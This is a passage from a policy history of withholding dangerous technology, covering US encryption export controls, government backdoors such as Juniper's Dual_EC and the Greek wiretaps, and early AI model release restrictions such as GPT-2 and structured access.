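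The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, the case went back to the original judges, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code.

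Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to export the software. A district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should still consider what the code does, and that national security might outweigh the right to publish if the government could show that the harm was real. It sent the case back to the district court to consider the new, looser export rules.

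The cases established less than people often claim. Junger's appeal produced a lasting ruling that source code is protected speech, but no court made a final decision on whether the government could require a licence to publish it. The government avoided the risk of a Supreme Court judgment by changing its rules.

### The 1996 compromise and the DES machine

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council to study the whole policy. Thirteen of the sixteen experts on its panel received security clearances, and many were former officials, so opponents of the controls expected the panel to back the administration. But in 1996 it concluded that the advantages of more widespread cryptography outweighed the disadvantages "on balance", and that companies should be able to export DES easily. It also thought widespread use was inevitable in the long run. The panel wanted to relax the controls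 step by step rather than abolish them. Its judgement on condition 6, the balance of harms, carries weight because most of its members had clearance to see secret evidence.

At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The change was smaller than it looked, because the licensing staff moved too, the Justice Department gained a vote, and officials still did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy equivalent products elsewhere. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery.

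The compromise depended on 56-bit keys providing some security, and officials encouraged the belief that they did. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group in San Francisco, quotes testimony to a Senate subcommittee that a single 56-bit message had taken 14,000 computers four months to decrypt, and that the FBI obviously lacked such resources. EFF set out to prove this belief wrong by building a machine to decrypt 56-bit messages.

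The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to an array of custom chips, each trying one key after another. It took less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. In July 1998 EFF entered it in a contest to decrypt a message that RSA Laboratories had encrypted with DES. EFF reported that the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working over the internet, was 39 days.

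At 88 billion keys a second, the machine would have needed about nine and a half days to try all 72 quadrillion keys, but with a little luck it found this one after testing a quarter of them. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, gives an average of 4.5 days per key, which fits the slightly higher speed of 92 billion keys a second in Rambus' *DES Key Search*. At 88 billion keys a second, trying every possible key would take about 12 seconds for 40-bit keys and roughly 10²⁰ years for 128-bit keys. In January 1999 the same machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

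Cryptographers had predicted a machine like EFF's since the 1970s, so it mainly hurt the credibility of officials. Only five weeks earlier, Robert Litt of the Justice Department had denied that the FBI could crack DES. EFF published the full design only on paper, because posting it online might have been an illegal export.

In September 1998, two months after EFF broke DES, the government dropped the key-recovery promise and let companies export 56-bit products to most of the world. By then customers wanted 128 bits, and few saw any reason to settle for less, because longer keys take almost no extra work to build or run.

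### Foreign products and the relaxation of 2000

Encryption was increasingly available from outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. Britain led with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the foreign products used ciphers stronger than DES. In all, 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries made or distributed encryption products. The 1999 survey rated the foreign products, on average, as comparable in quality to American ones.

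These figures should be read with some caution. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the work. The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, and they counted products without measuring how many people used them. Only about a fifth of the products qualified as strong. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets, and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised.

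Still, some foreign firms profited from the controls. The German company Brokat got into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, and encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had helped a competitor enter a much larger business than the one they covered.

The administration tried to close the gap by persuading other countries to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to lift controls on mass-market products with keys up to 64 bits and to review stronger ones. But each country still made its own licensing decisions. European governments then learned more about Echelon, an American-led interception network that a report to the European Parliament accused of targeting commercial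 traffic. They became less willing to leave their companies with encryption that the NSA could break.

A bill to loosen export controls gained 258 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but too few to override a veto. On 16 September 1999, with a version of the bill heading for the House floor, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that he was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. They add two less visible pressures. Loose groups of volunteers around the world were now writing open-source software, so officials had no single manufacturer to license. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would stay insecure as long as its makers could not export secure versions.

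The new rules came out on 14 January 2000. After one technical review, a company could export encryption with any key length to private customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Companies could also export retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post open-source encryption code as long as they notified the government. The European Union ended controls on trade among its members and close partners that summer, and the United States followed within weeks.

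The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls that survived, including reviews before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armed forces. Products meant to protect large communications networks, the main target of American interception, did not count as retail. The government had given up control over individual users but kept it where it mattered most to the NSA.

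### What the controls achieved

Although Diffie and Landau opposed the policy, they write that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Even in the last decade it achieved more than accounts of its failure usually suggest. RSA had been public since 1977 and PGP had been free since 1991, yet in the late 1990s nearly all secure web connections still used keys that a well-equipped attacker could break. A determined person could get strong encryption in an afternoon, but most people never tried. Conditions 2 and 3, keeping others out and having no rival supplier, therefore still held for almost everyone except determined users.

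The delay in strong encryption benefited an agency that collected traffic in bulk. The cr.yp.to blog quotes a 2010 British intelligence presentation which says that the NSA had spent a decade attacking internet encryption, and that "vast amounts" of encrypted data had gone to waste until then. If the agencies lost that much data once strong encryption was common, several more years without it must have helped them considerably. Outsiders can't tell how much, since the results are secret.

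The controls were much less use against criminals, who could download PGP. Blaze found that, in the official wiretap count for 2010, police had met encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never kept them from the evidence. They had learned to go to the computers at either end, where the text is readable. The count gives little support to the fear that had produced Clipper, though it leaves out wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption, and it does not cover espionage.

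The delay left ordinary users with weaker security, and some were still affected in 2015. When a browser connects to a website, they first agree on which ciphers to use. Programmers in the 1990s had included weak "export-grade" options so that the export editions could connect, and many never removed them. In the FREAK attack, an attacker between the two changed the browser's opening request to specify export-grade RSA. A website that still had the option sent a 512-bit key, and a bug made several widely used browsers accept it. The attacker could then factor the key, which by 2015 took only hours on rented computers, and read or alter the traffic.

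Researchers disclosed Logjam a few months later. It used the same trick on the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, again with 512-bit numbers, but this time the flaw was in the protocol itself. Many websites also shared the same prime number, so an attacker could do most of the calculation once and reuse it. Both attacks worked against people who had never used an export edition, including Americans. Programmers share the blame for leaving obsolete options in place for fifteen years, but those options would not have existed without the export rules.

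In her 2024 keynote on the crypto wars, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, argued that the wars' legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption" and to bring on mass surveillance by companies. She said that online commerce and corporate databases could not have grown as they did without strong encryption.

Bernstein replied on the cr.yp.to blog that they were already growing without them. Amazon's revenue rose about a hundredfold between 1996 and 1999, from $15.75 million to $1.64 billion, while export controls were in force. Credit bureaus and marketing firms had been compiling computer files on people since the 1960s. Facebook had half a billion users in 2010, when connections to it were reportedly unencrypted.

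Bernstein fought the controls himself and has a stake in the answer, but his dates seriously weaken Whittaker's argument. They cannot show how commerce would have fared if 512-bit RSA had remained the limit as factoring got easier. They also undercut some of his side's allies in Congress, who had warned that the controls would devastate the electronic economy, because online shops did very well with weak ciphers. Bernstein's own reason for suing, that he had concluded the controls were helping attackers, is more convincing.

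## Backdoors and hacking tools reserved for governments, 2000 to 2025

Exceptional access is any built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data that others cannot read. The Clipper chip was an early attempt at it. Exceptional access is a closer parallel to vetted access for AI than the export rules were, because it creates a dangerous power, the ability to open other people's messages, and reserves it for officials with a warrant. The export rules mostly kept a protective tool away from foreigners. Exceptional access is safe only if those officials do not abuse it (condition 5) and nobody else gets it (condition 2).

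Governments began asking for access to encrypted data again in 2014, as Apple and Google started to encrypt phones by default. James Comey, the FBI's director, said he wanted a "front door", governed by court orders and clear rules. He granted that hackers would exploit any weakness, but thought it safer to plan for access while designing a product than to improvise later. After the murders at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, the British prime minister, David Cameron, said the country must not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a signed warrant.

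### The case against exceptional access

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) answered both men in *Keys under doormats*. Most of the fifteen authors had worked on the 1997 report on key escrow.

Giving governments access to encrypted messages would undo forward secrecy, which many services now use. With forward secrecy, two devices agree on a new key for each exchange and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks into the company next year cannot read this year's messages. Escrow usually works by encrypting a copy of each message key with a public key belonging to an escrow agent. Anyone who steals the agent's private key can then open every message sent under it. Modern systems also tend to use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so an escrow agent could forge messages as well as read them.

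The next objection is complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to build and test the access features. Police would normally use these features in secret, which would make faults harder to find. Telephone companies had fewer products and more money, yet when the NSA examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping laws, it found security problems in every switch submitted for testing.

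The keys would also be an unusually attractive target. Engineers normally protect very valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several holders, but police want access quickly and often, which rules out both. Abelson and colleagues cite the Chinese hackers who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of China's agents the Americans were watching.

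"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argues that jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted data. If a British company's app has users in China, the Chinese government can demand the same access that Britain has. Somebody would have to decide which governments respect the rule of law enough to qualify, since encryption can't settle that, and get the others to accept the decision.

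*Keys under doormats* explains well how access could go wrong but says little about how often it would. It complains, with some justification, that officials had never described a system precisely enough to test. It also questions whether such a system is needed. In a shorter version of the paper, also titled *Keys Under Doormats*, Neumann (2015) recalls the FBI's incorrect 1992 forecast that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible.

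### The reply from GCHQ

Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Think about Access by Law Enforcement to Encrypted Electronic Data* makes the simplest reply, that some security risk may be acceptable if it helps solve crimes. People accept such trade-offs elsewhere, but they need to see a design to judge this one. Two senior GCHQ mathematicians outlined such a design.

Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, agree with much of the case against escrow. They call a government-controlled global key "a catastrophically dumb solution" and accept that police cannot expect to get into everything. They want a person at the company to carry out each request, so that nobody can use the access in bulk.

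Levy and Robinson's suggestion relies on how messaging companies already set up chats. When a user starts a chat, the company's computers send the phone the keys it needs to encrypt messages for each participant. Under a warrant, the company could add an investigator as another participant and suppress the usual notice. The messages would still be encrypted from end to end, but the investigator could read them too. They compare this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines.

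The design avoids two of the objections to escrow, since it needs no store of keys and does not expose old messages. But it requires the app to conceal who is in the conversation, and a hacker inside the company, or a government with power over its staff, could use the same code to hide a participant. Levy and Robinson answer that users already trust the company not to abuse its control of their software. That is true, but the company has not previously had a legal duty to deceive some of them. On jurisdiction, they propose that governments agree on minimum standards for whose requests companies should accept, and admit that this is hard.

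Access to phones in police custody raises fewer of these problems, because an officer has to have the phone. A Carnegie Endowment (2019) working group found more common ground on this than on messaging. But Levy and Robinson, who were also looking for a compromise, thought phones might prove the harder case, since changing a phone's hardware is more difficult than updating an app.

### Greece, 2004 to 2005

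The Greek case involved a wiretapping function that the phone company had not bought. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

Vodafone Greece used switches made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Software in the switches could copy calls and send the copies to the police. A separate management program recorded each warrant, so that an auditor could compare the warrants with the taps actually running. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a newspaper report that phone companies had to pay Ericsson millions for the equipment and passwords to activate the copying software. Vodafone had not ordered the wiretapping option, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying software anyway, without the management program that would have revealed its misuse.

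In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' software. Their code started taps directly, kept the list of tapped numbers in its own hidden memory, and changed the commands that would have shown it running. It sent copies of the calls to 14 other mobile phones. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the American embassy.

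The taps ran until the following March. Vodafone discovered them only because the rogue software interfered with text messages and the switch logged errors. The company removed the code at once, which probably warned the intruders. The next day its head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, died in an apparent suicide. Investigators never established whether he had been involved. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million.

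Prevelakis and Spinellis, writing in 2007, did not know who had tapped the phones. In February 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official, William Basil, and The Intercept (2015) reported that both the CIA and the NSA had taken part. Bamford (2015), who wrote that investigation, gives the fullest version of the allegation in *A Death in Athens*. He claims that the Greek government had secretly let the Americans tap phones for the Olympics, and that they promised to remove the software afterwards but used it against Greek leaders instead. Statewatch's *GREECE* reports that a prosecutor later proposed putting Basil on trial, but nobody has proved the allegation in court. If Bamford is right, the culprits were trusted users, and better security against outsiders would not have stopped them.

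### Juniper's altered constant, 2015

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with a random number generator. NIST approved one called Dual_EC that the NSA had promoted. It uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is not feasible. The generator works like this:

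1. It holds a secret number *s*, its current state.
2. It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate.
3. It calculates *sP*, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next state.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. The output looks random to anyone without *d*, but someone who has it can recover *sQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and then multiply by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, this gives the generator's next state and so every number it will produce from then on.

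Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says in a lecture that two researchers publicised the weakness in 2007. NIST withdrew its approval only in 2014, after the documents leaked by Edward Snowden led many people to suspect that the NSA knew *d*.

Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments used for private connections over the internet. Juniper had chosen its own *Q* and meant to pass the output through a second generator, but a programming error skipped that step. In December 2015 the company announced that unknown attackers had tampered with its code. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found two back doors. One was a built-in password that let anyone who knew it log in as an administrator (The Register, 2015). The other was a new value of *Q*. Whoever chose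 it could presumably calculate the matching *d* and read recorded traffic without leaving a trace.

The attackers replaced a constant with one that matched a secret number of their own, so they did not need to steal the NSA's, if it had one. Juniper issued a repair but never said what the attackers had read, so nobody can quantify the damage. The case is strong evidence that a weakness meant for one party can serve another, but weaker evidence about a carefully built access system, because this one depended on a mistake by Juniper.

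### Salt Typhoon, 2024

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American phone companies to build their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for China, whom investigators called Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of Verizon, AT&T and other carriers and might have reached the systems used for these wiretaps. In November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. The hackers had also stolen call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

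A list of wiretap targets shows a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has noticed. Nine years earlier, *Keys under doormats* had described the same loss at Google. After the intrusions, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had criticised for a decade.

Much of the theft probably had nothing to do with the wiretap law. The hackers exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and carriers would have held call records without it. Public evidence shows that the intruders copied surveillance information, but not whether they used the wiretap systems to listen to calls.

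### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Governments that cannot get access from a company can still break into a target's computer. According to an essay from the think tank CIRSD, the NSA agreed not to oppose the relaxation of export rules in 2000 in return for support for building up its hacking. Levy and Robinson warn that to hack phones and computers, an agency has to keep a stock of flaws that it has not told the manufacturers about, and anyone else can find and use the same flaws.

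EternalBlue, an NSA program, was part of such a stock. It exploited a flaw in the file-sharing software of Microsoft Windows to let an attacker take over another computer on a network without a password. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

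On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The Department of Health later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage reach $4 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

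The NotPetya attack began on 27 June. The attackers, whom the same two governments identified as Russian military officers, hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies worldwide. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the shipping line Maersk up to $300 million. The White House estimated total losses at more than $10 billion.

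These sums overstate the damage caused by the leak alone. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry appeared, and many victims had not installed it. NotPetya could also steal passwords from one computer and use them on the next, so it infected patched machines too. But the leak gave attackers a finished, reliable weapon for free, and if the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, far fewer vulnerable computers would have remained. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that EternalBlue had produced a remarkable amount of intelligence, but that intelligence is secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

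NSA tools may also have reached an adversary without a leak, because an agency that uses a hacking tool against an adversary's computers risks giving away a copy. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copies. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools from an attack the group had observed.

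### Export controls on intrusion software

Private companies were selling hacking tools too, some of them to governments that spied on journalists and dissidents. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that had agreed limits on encryption in 1998, added items related to "intrusion software" to their control lists. They defined it roughly as software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or make the computer follow outside instructions. The rules covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

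That last part alarmed security researchers. Researchers often convince a manufacturer that a flaw is real by writing a program that exploits it and explaining how the program works. Under the new wording, this explanation could count as knowledge for developing intrusion software. When the Commerce Department proposed American rules in May 2015, Google said it might need thousands of licences to handle reports of flaws and let its engineers in different countries talk to each other. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and dropped the draft.

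The Wassenaar members amended the text in December 2017 to exempt exchanges of knowledge for reporting flaws or responding to attacks. The United States' own version took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for defensive work. The original rule was meant to classify knowledge by its possible uses, but attack and defence use much the same knowledge. The amended rule depends on what the person is doing, which is easier to check when the recipient is the manufacturer of the faulty product (condition 1).

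Licensing also did not settle who should have the tools. Italy had given the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence, and Israel's defence ministry approved exports of the spyware Pegasus, which several governments used against journalists. Condition 5 failed here too, among both the officials who granted access and the customers who received it.

### Britain and Apple

Since 2016 the British home secretary has been able to give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains that a judicial commissioner has to approve a notice, and that the notice does not itself authorise anyone to read anything.

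Apple normally keeps keys to customers' iCloud accounts so it can restore lost data and comply with warrants. Its optional Advanced Data Protection leaves the keys only with the user. In late 2024 Britain's home secretary reportedly issued a notice requiring Apple to build a backdoor, including for users outside Britain. Apple refused, and in February 2025 it withdrew the feature from British customers instead. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, the withdrawal affected backups, photos and notes, while iMessage, FaceTime and health data stayed end-to-end encrypted.

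The tribunal judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recount that in August 2025 the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' data, and that by October newspapers were reporting a new order. IBTimes UK describes the new order as limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

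On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, something the government had refused to do for almost two years. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Until then the notice stands and British users remain without the feature, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

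The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that online data should be no different. The Home Office also says that it does not want blanket access and that every request for an account needs its own authorisation, according to Silicon UK's *Court Rejects UK Government Bid For Secrecy On Apple Case*. These rules limit the police but do not stop a thief who breaks into Apple, and every British customer is now at slightly more risk of such a theft. A suspect who knows about the notice can encrypt files with another program before uploading them. The secrecy is also hard to reconcile with Levy and Robinson's sixth principle, that transparency is essential.

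### Secrets that held

Some secrets have lasted for decades. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German ciphers during the Second World War, but the public learned of the codebreaking only in the 1970s. Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper chip, stayed secret until the NSA itself published it in 1998.

The best counterexample to *Keys under doormats* is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and weakened many of its machines to read customers' messages. Iran became suspicious and arrested a salesman in 1992, but the full story came out only in 2020. No other country is known to have exploited the weakness on a large scale, although the Soviet Union and China distrusted the machines and never bought them. A back door can therefore stay reserved for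 its owners for decades, at least when few people know of it and outsiders cannot easily study the product. Those conditions are rare for software that anyone can download and take apart. Crypto AG's owners also read the messages of friendly governments, so the secret was in trusted hands only from the owners' point of view.

Nobody knows how typical the failures are. A wiretap system that works properly for thirty years does not make the news, so the public record makes these systems look worse than they are. Undetected thefts are also missing from the record, which has the opposite effect. The Greek taps, for example, were discovered only because some text messages failed to arrive.

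## AI developers begin to withhold models, 2019 to 2024

In 2019, AI researchers normally published their methods, and often their trained models too. The first well-known exception was a program that could write a few paragraphs of passable English, developed by OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. On familiar subjects it wrote reasonable text about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. It published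 a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the collection of web pages.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, the model the company had held back. OpenAI thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time for discussion, but admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision. Dario Amodei, a co-author, now argues for restricting much stronger systems.

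Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that critics saw OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model as odd marketing, a breach of academic norms, or the work of young people who did not understand the world. EFF left open whether withholding was right, but criticized how OpenAI had handled it and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

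Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop the techniques behind such models, was undecided about withholding GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) guessed that reproducing the model would cost about $100,000 and take another organisation at least a couple of months. He thought the delay was worth having, since people rarely prepare for a threat until they see it. But he also thought a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay for a copy, while small groups trying to resist the campaign could not.

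In May 2019 OpenAI turned the delay into what it called a staged release. It published a model about a quarter of the full size that month, a half-size model in August, and the full model in November. The company explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the pauses gave it time to study risks and benefits before each step. It also shared the unreleased versions with four research institutions under a legal agreement, an early and very small form of vetted access.

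By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them followed its example and held back their own large models, but two master's students at Brown University put their model's weights online. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2* how the pair, who had never worked on language modelling, adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt the collection of web pages from links on Reddit. Google donated the computing, which was worth about $50,000. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests they used.

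OpenAI's lead over a public copy lasted about six months, while GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted several years. One likely reason for the difference is that GCHQ kept its discovery secret, whereas OpenAI announced that such a model could be built and roughly how to build it. Howard thinks that showing a problem can be solved is often the hardest step in developing a technology. Clark suspects that OpenAI's secrecy also provoked people into copying the model to prove the company wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had released it.

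When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or cases of misuse. One of its partners, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that GPT-2 could be retrained to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Another, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the half-size one 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

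Detecting the model's text automatically was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its detector caught about 95% of the generated text, but the company thought a usable system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. A detector that misjudges 5% of human-written posts would wrongly flag 50,000 in every million.

The lack of misuse is weak evidence for either side, because the model may have been harmless, the delay may have helped, or the misuse may have escaped notice. Clark's later verdict is more informative, because he had helped make the forecast. He writes that everything on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly years later, with much better systems, and with less effect than he had feared. The most disruptive use, which nobody had listed, was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. He thinks the team went wrong by imagining what an evil OpenAI would do, when few groups had comparable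 skill. Abuse became common only when companies made the technology easy to use.

Clark also estimated that training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019, double an outside estimate of $50,000, and that the equivalent cost in 2024 was $500, a figure he had also doubled to be cautious. That is a 200-fold drop in five years, or nearly threefold a year, and he concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls this fast. The figures are rough, but they show that an old capability gets cheap, which matters most to anyone promising to prevent misuse for ever. At the same rate, the cost of training a $100 million model would take about six and a half years to fall to $100,000. Defenders could do a lot in that time if no wealthy rival matched the model first, but in practice rivals have been much faster.

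### When publication helps attackers

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Grover's developers, who had built the model to study fake news, replied that attackers would make their own models anyway, that defenders had to understand the attack, and that secrecy was poor protection. Cipher designers similarly assume that the enemy knows the method.

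In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that these lessons apply to AI. They reasoned that publication most helps moderately skilled attackers, who can use the knowledge but would not have found it alone. Publishing a new idea helps near-experts, while ready-made code helps people with less skill and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

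Defenders benefit if somebody can find a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it. This usually works for software, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. It works much less well for door locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses may have no remedy at all. Decades of research, for example, have not produced a vaccine against HIV.

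Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more often than the software, because it can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and forgers could train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They set aside the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so their analysis covers only part of condition 6, the balance of harms.

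They also addressed the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. Everyone can use that excuse, they argued, so a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. This is reasonable advice for a profession, but a government or company deciding whether to rely on secrecy has to predict what others will do, and the Brown students gave this excuse and published.

The framework remains more relevant than its examples. In 2020 the main worry was fake text and voices, but the models that companies restrict in 2026 can also find flaws in software. Shevlane and Dafoe thought openness was safest in software, because flaws can be patched. But a patch protects only those who install it, as the WannaCry attack showed.

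### Structured access

From 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on its own computers and let approved customers use it over a network, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of fear of misuse. Shevlane (2022) explained in *Structured Access* why this gives a developer more control than withholding some files and publishing others.

He starts from the idea that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer who shares the information may share too little for the model to work, or enough for people to use it for any purpose. Microsoft's researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes for that code online and get the whole chatbot working, including its offensive answers. Developers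 can avoid this problem by letting people use a model without giving them a copy.

1. The developer hosts the model, so users get only its answers, and the developer can watch their requests and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.
2. Because users have to log in, the developer can decide who they are and what they may do. OpenAI let GPT-3 customers extract keywords from a passage, forbade spam, and judged other uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.
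3. If an ability turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once.
4. Users cannot retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because they do not have the weights. Limits on the number of requests also hinder distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another in order to copy its abilities.

Some researchers had tried to build similar protection into models that people run on their own machines, for example by encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone alters them. Shevlane thought this would be difficult.

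Hosting mainly helps with condition 2, keeping everyone else out. It does little about condition 3, since a rival can still publish an equally strong model. Shevlane offered an argument and some early examples rather than test results, and he wrote before jailbreaking became common. His account of GPT-3 was also soon out of date. OpenAI was then discouraging customers from building open-ended chatbots, but in November 2022 it released one itself, ChatGPT, to anyone who signed up. Today's vetted-access programmes are based on the more selective approach he described, which gives different kinds of user different access.

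One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a great deal of power (condition 5). Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also questioned whether giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. Anyone can buy handcuffs, he pointed out, but they mostly help the police, who have the authority to arrest people. An employee cannot use the company's surveillance software to monitor the boss. These examples are a good answer to the claim that open models automatically help the weak. His case is less reassuring about the power of developers, because a government that takes over the decisions acquires the same power and may be harder to leave than a company.

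### The LLaMA leak

Some developers still tried to give the weights themselves to a selected group. Stability AI, a British company, planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion first as a hosted model and publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release in 2022. The leak only brought forward a release the company had intended.

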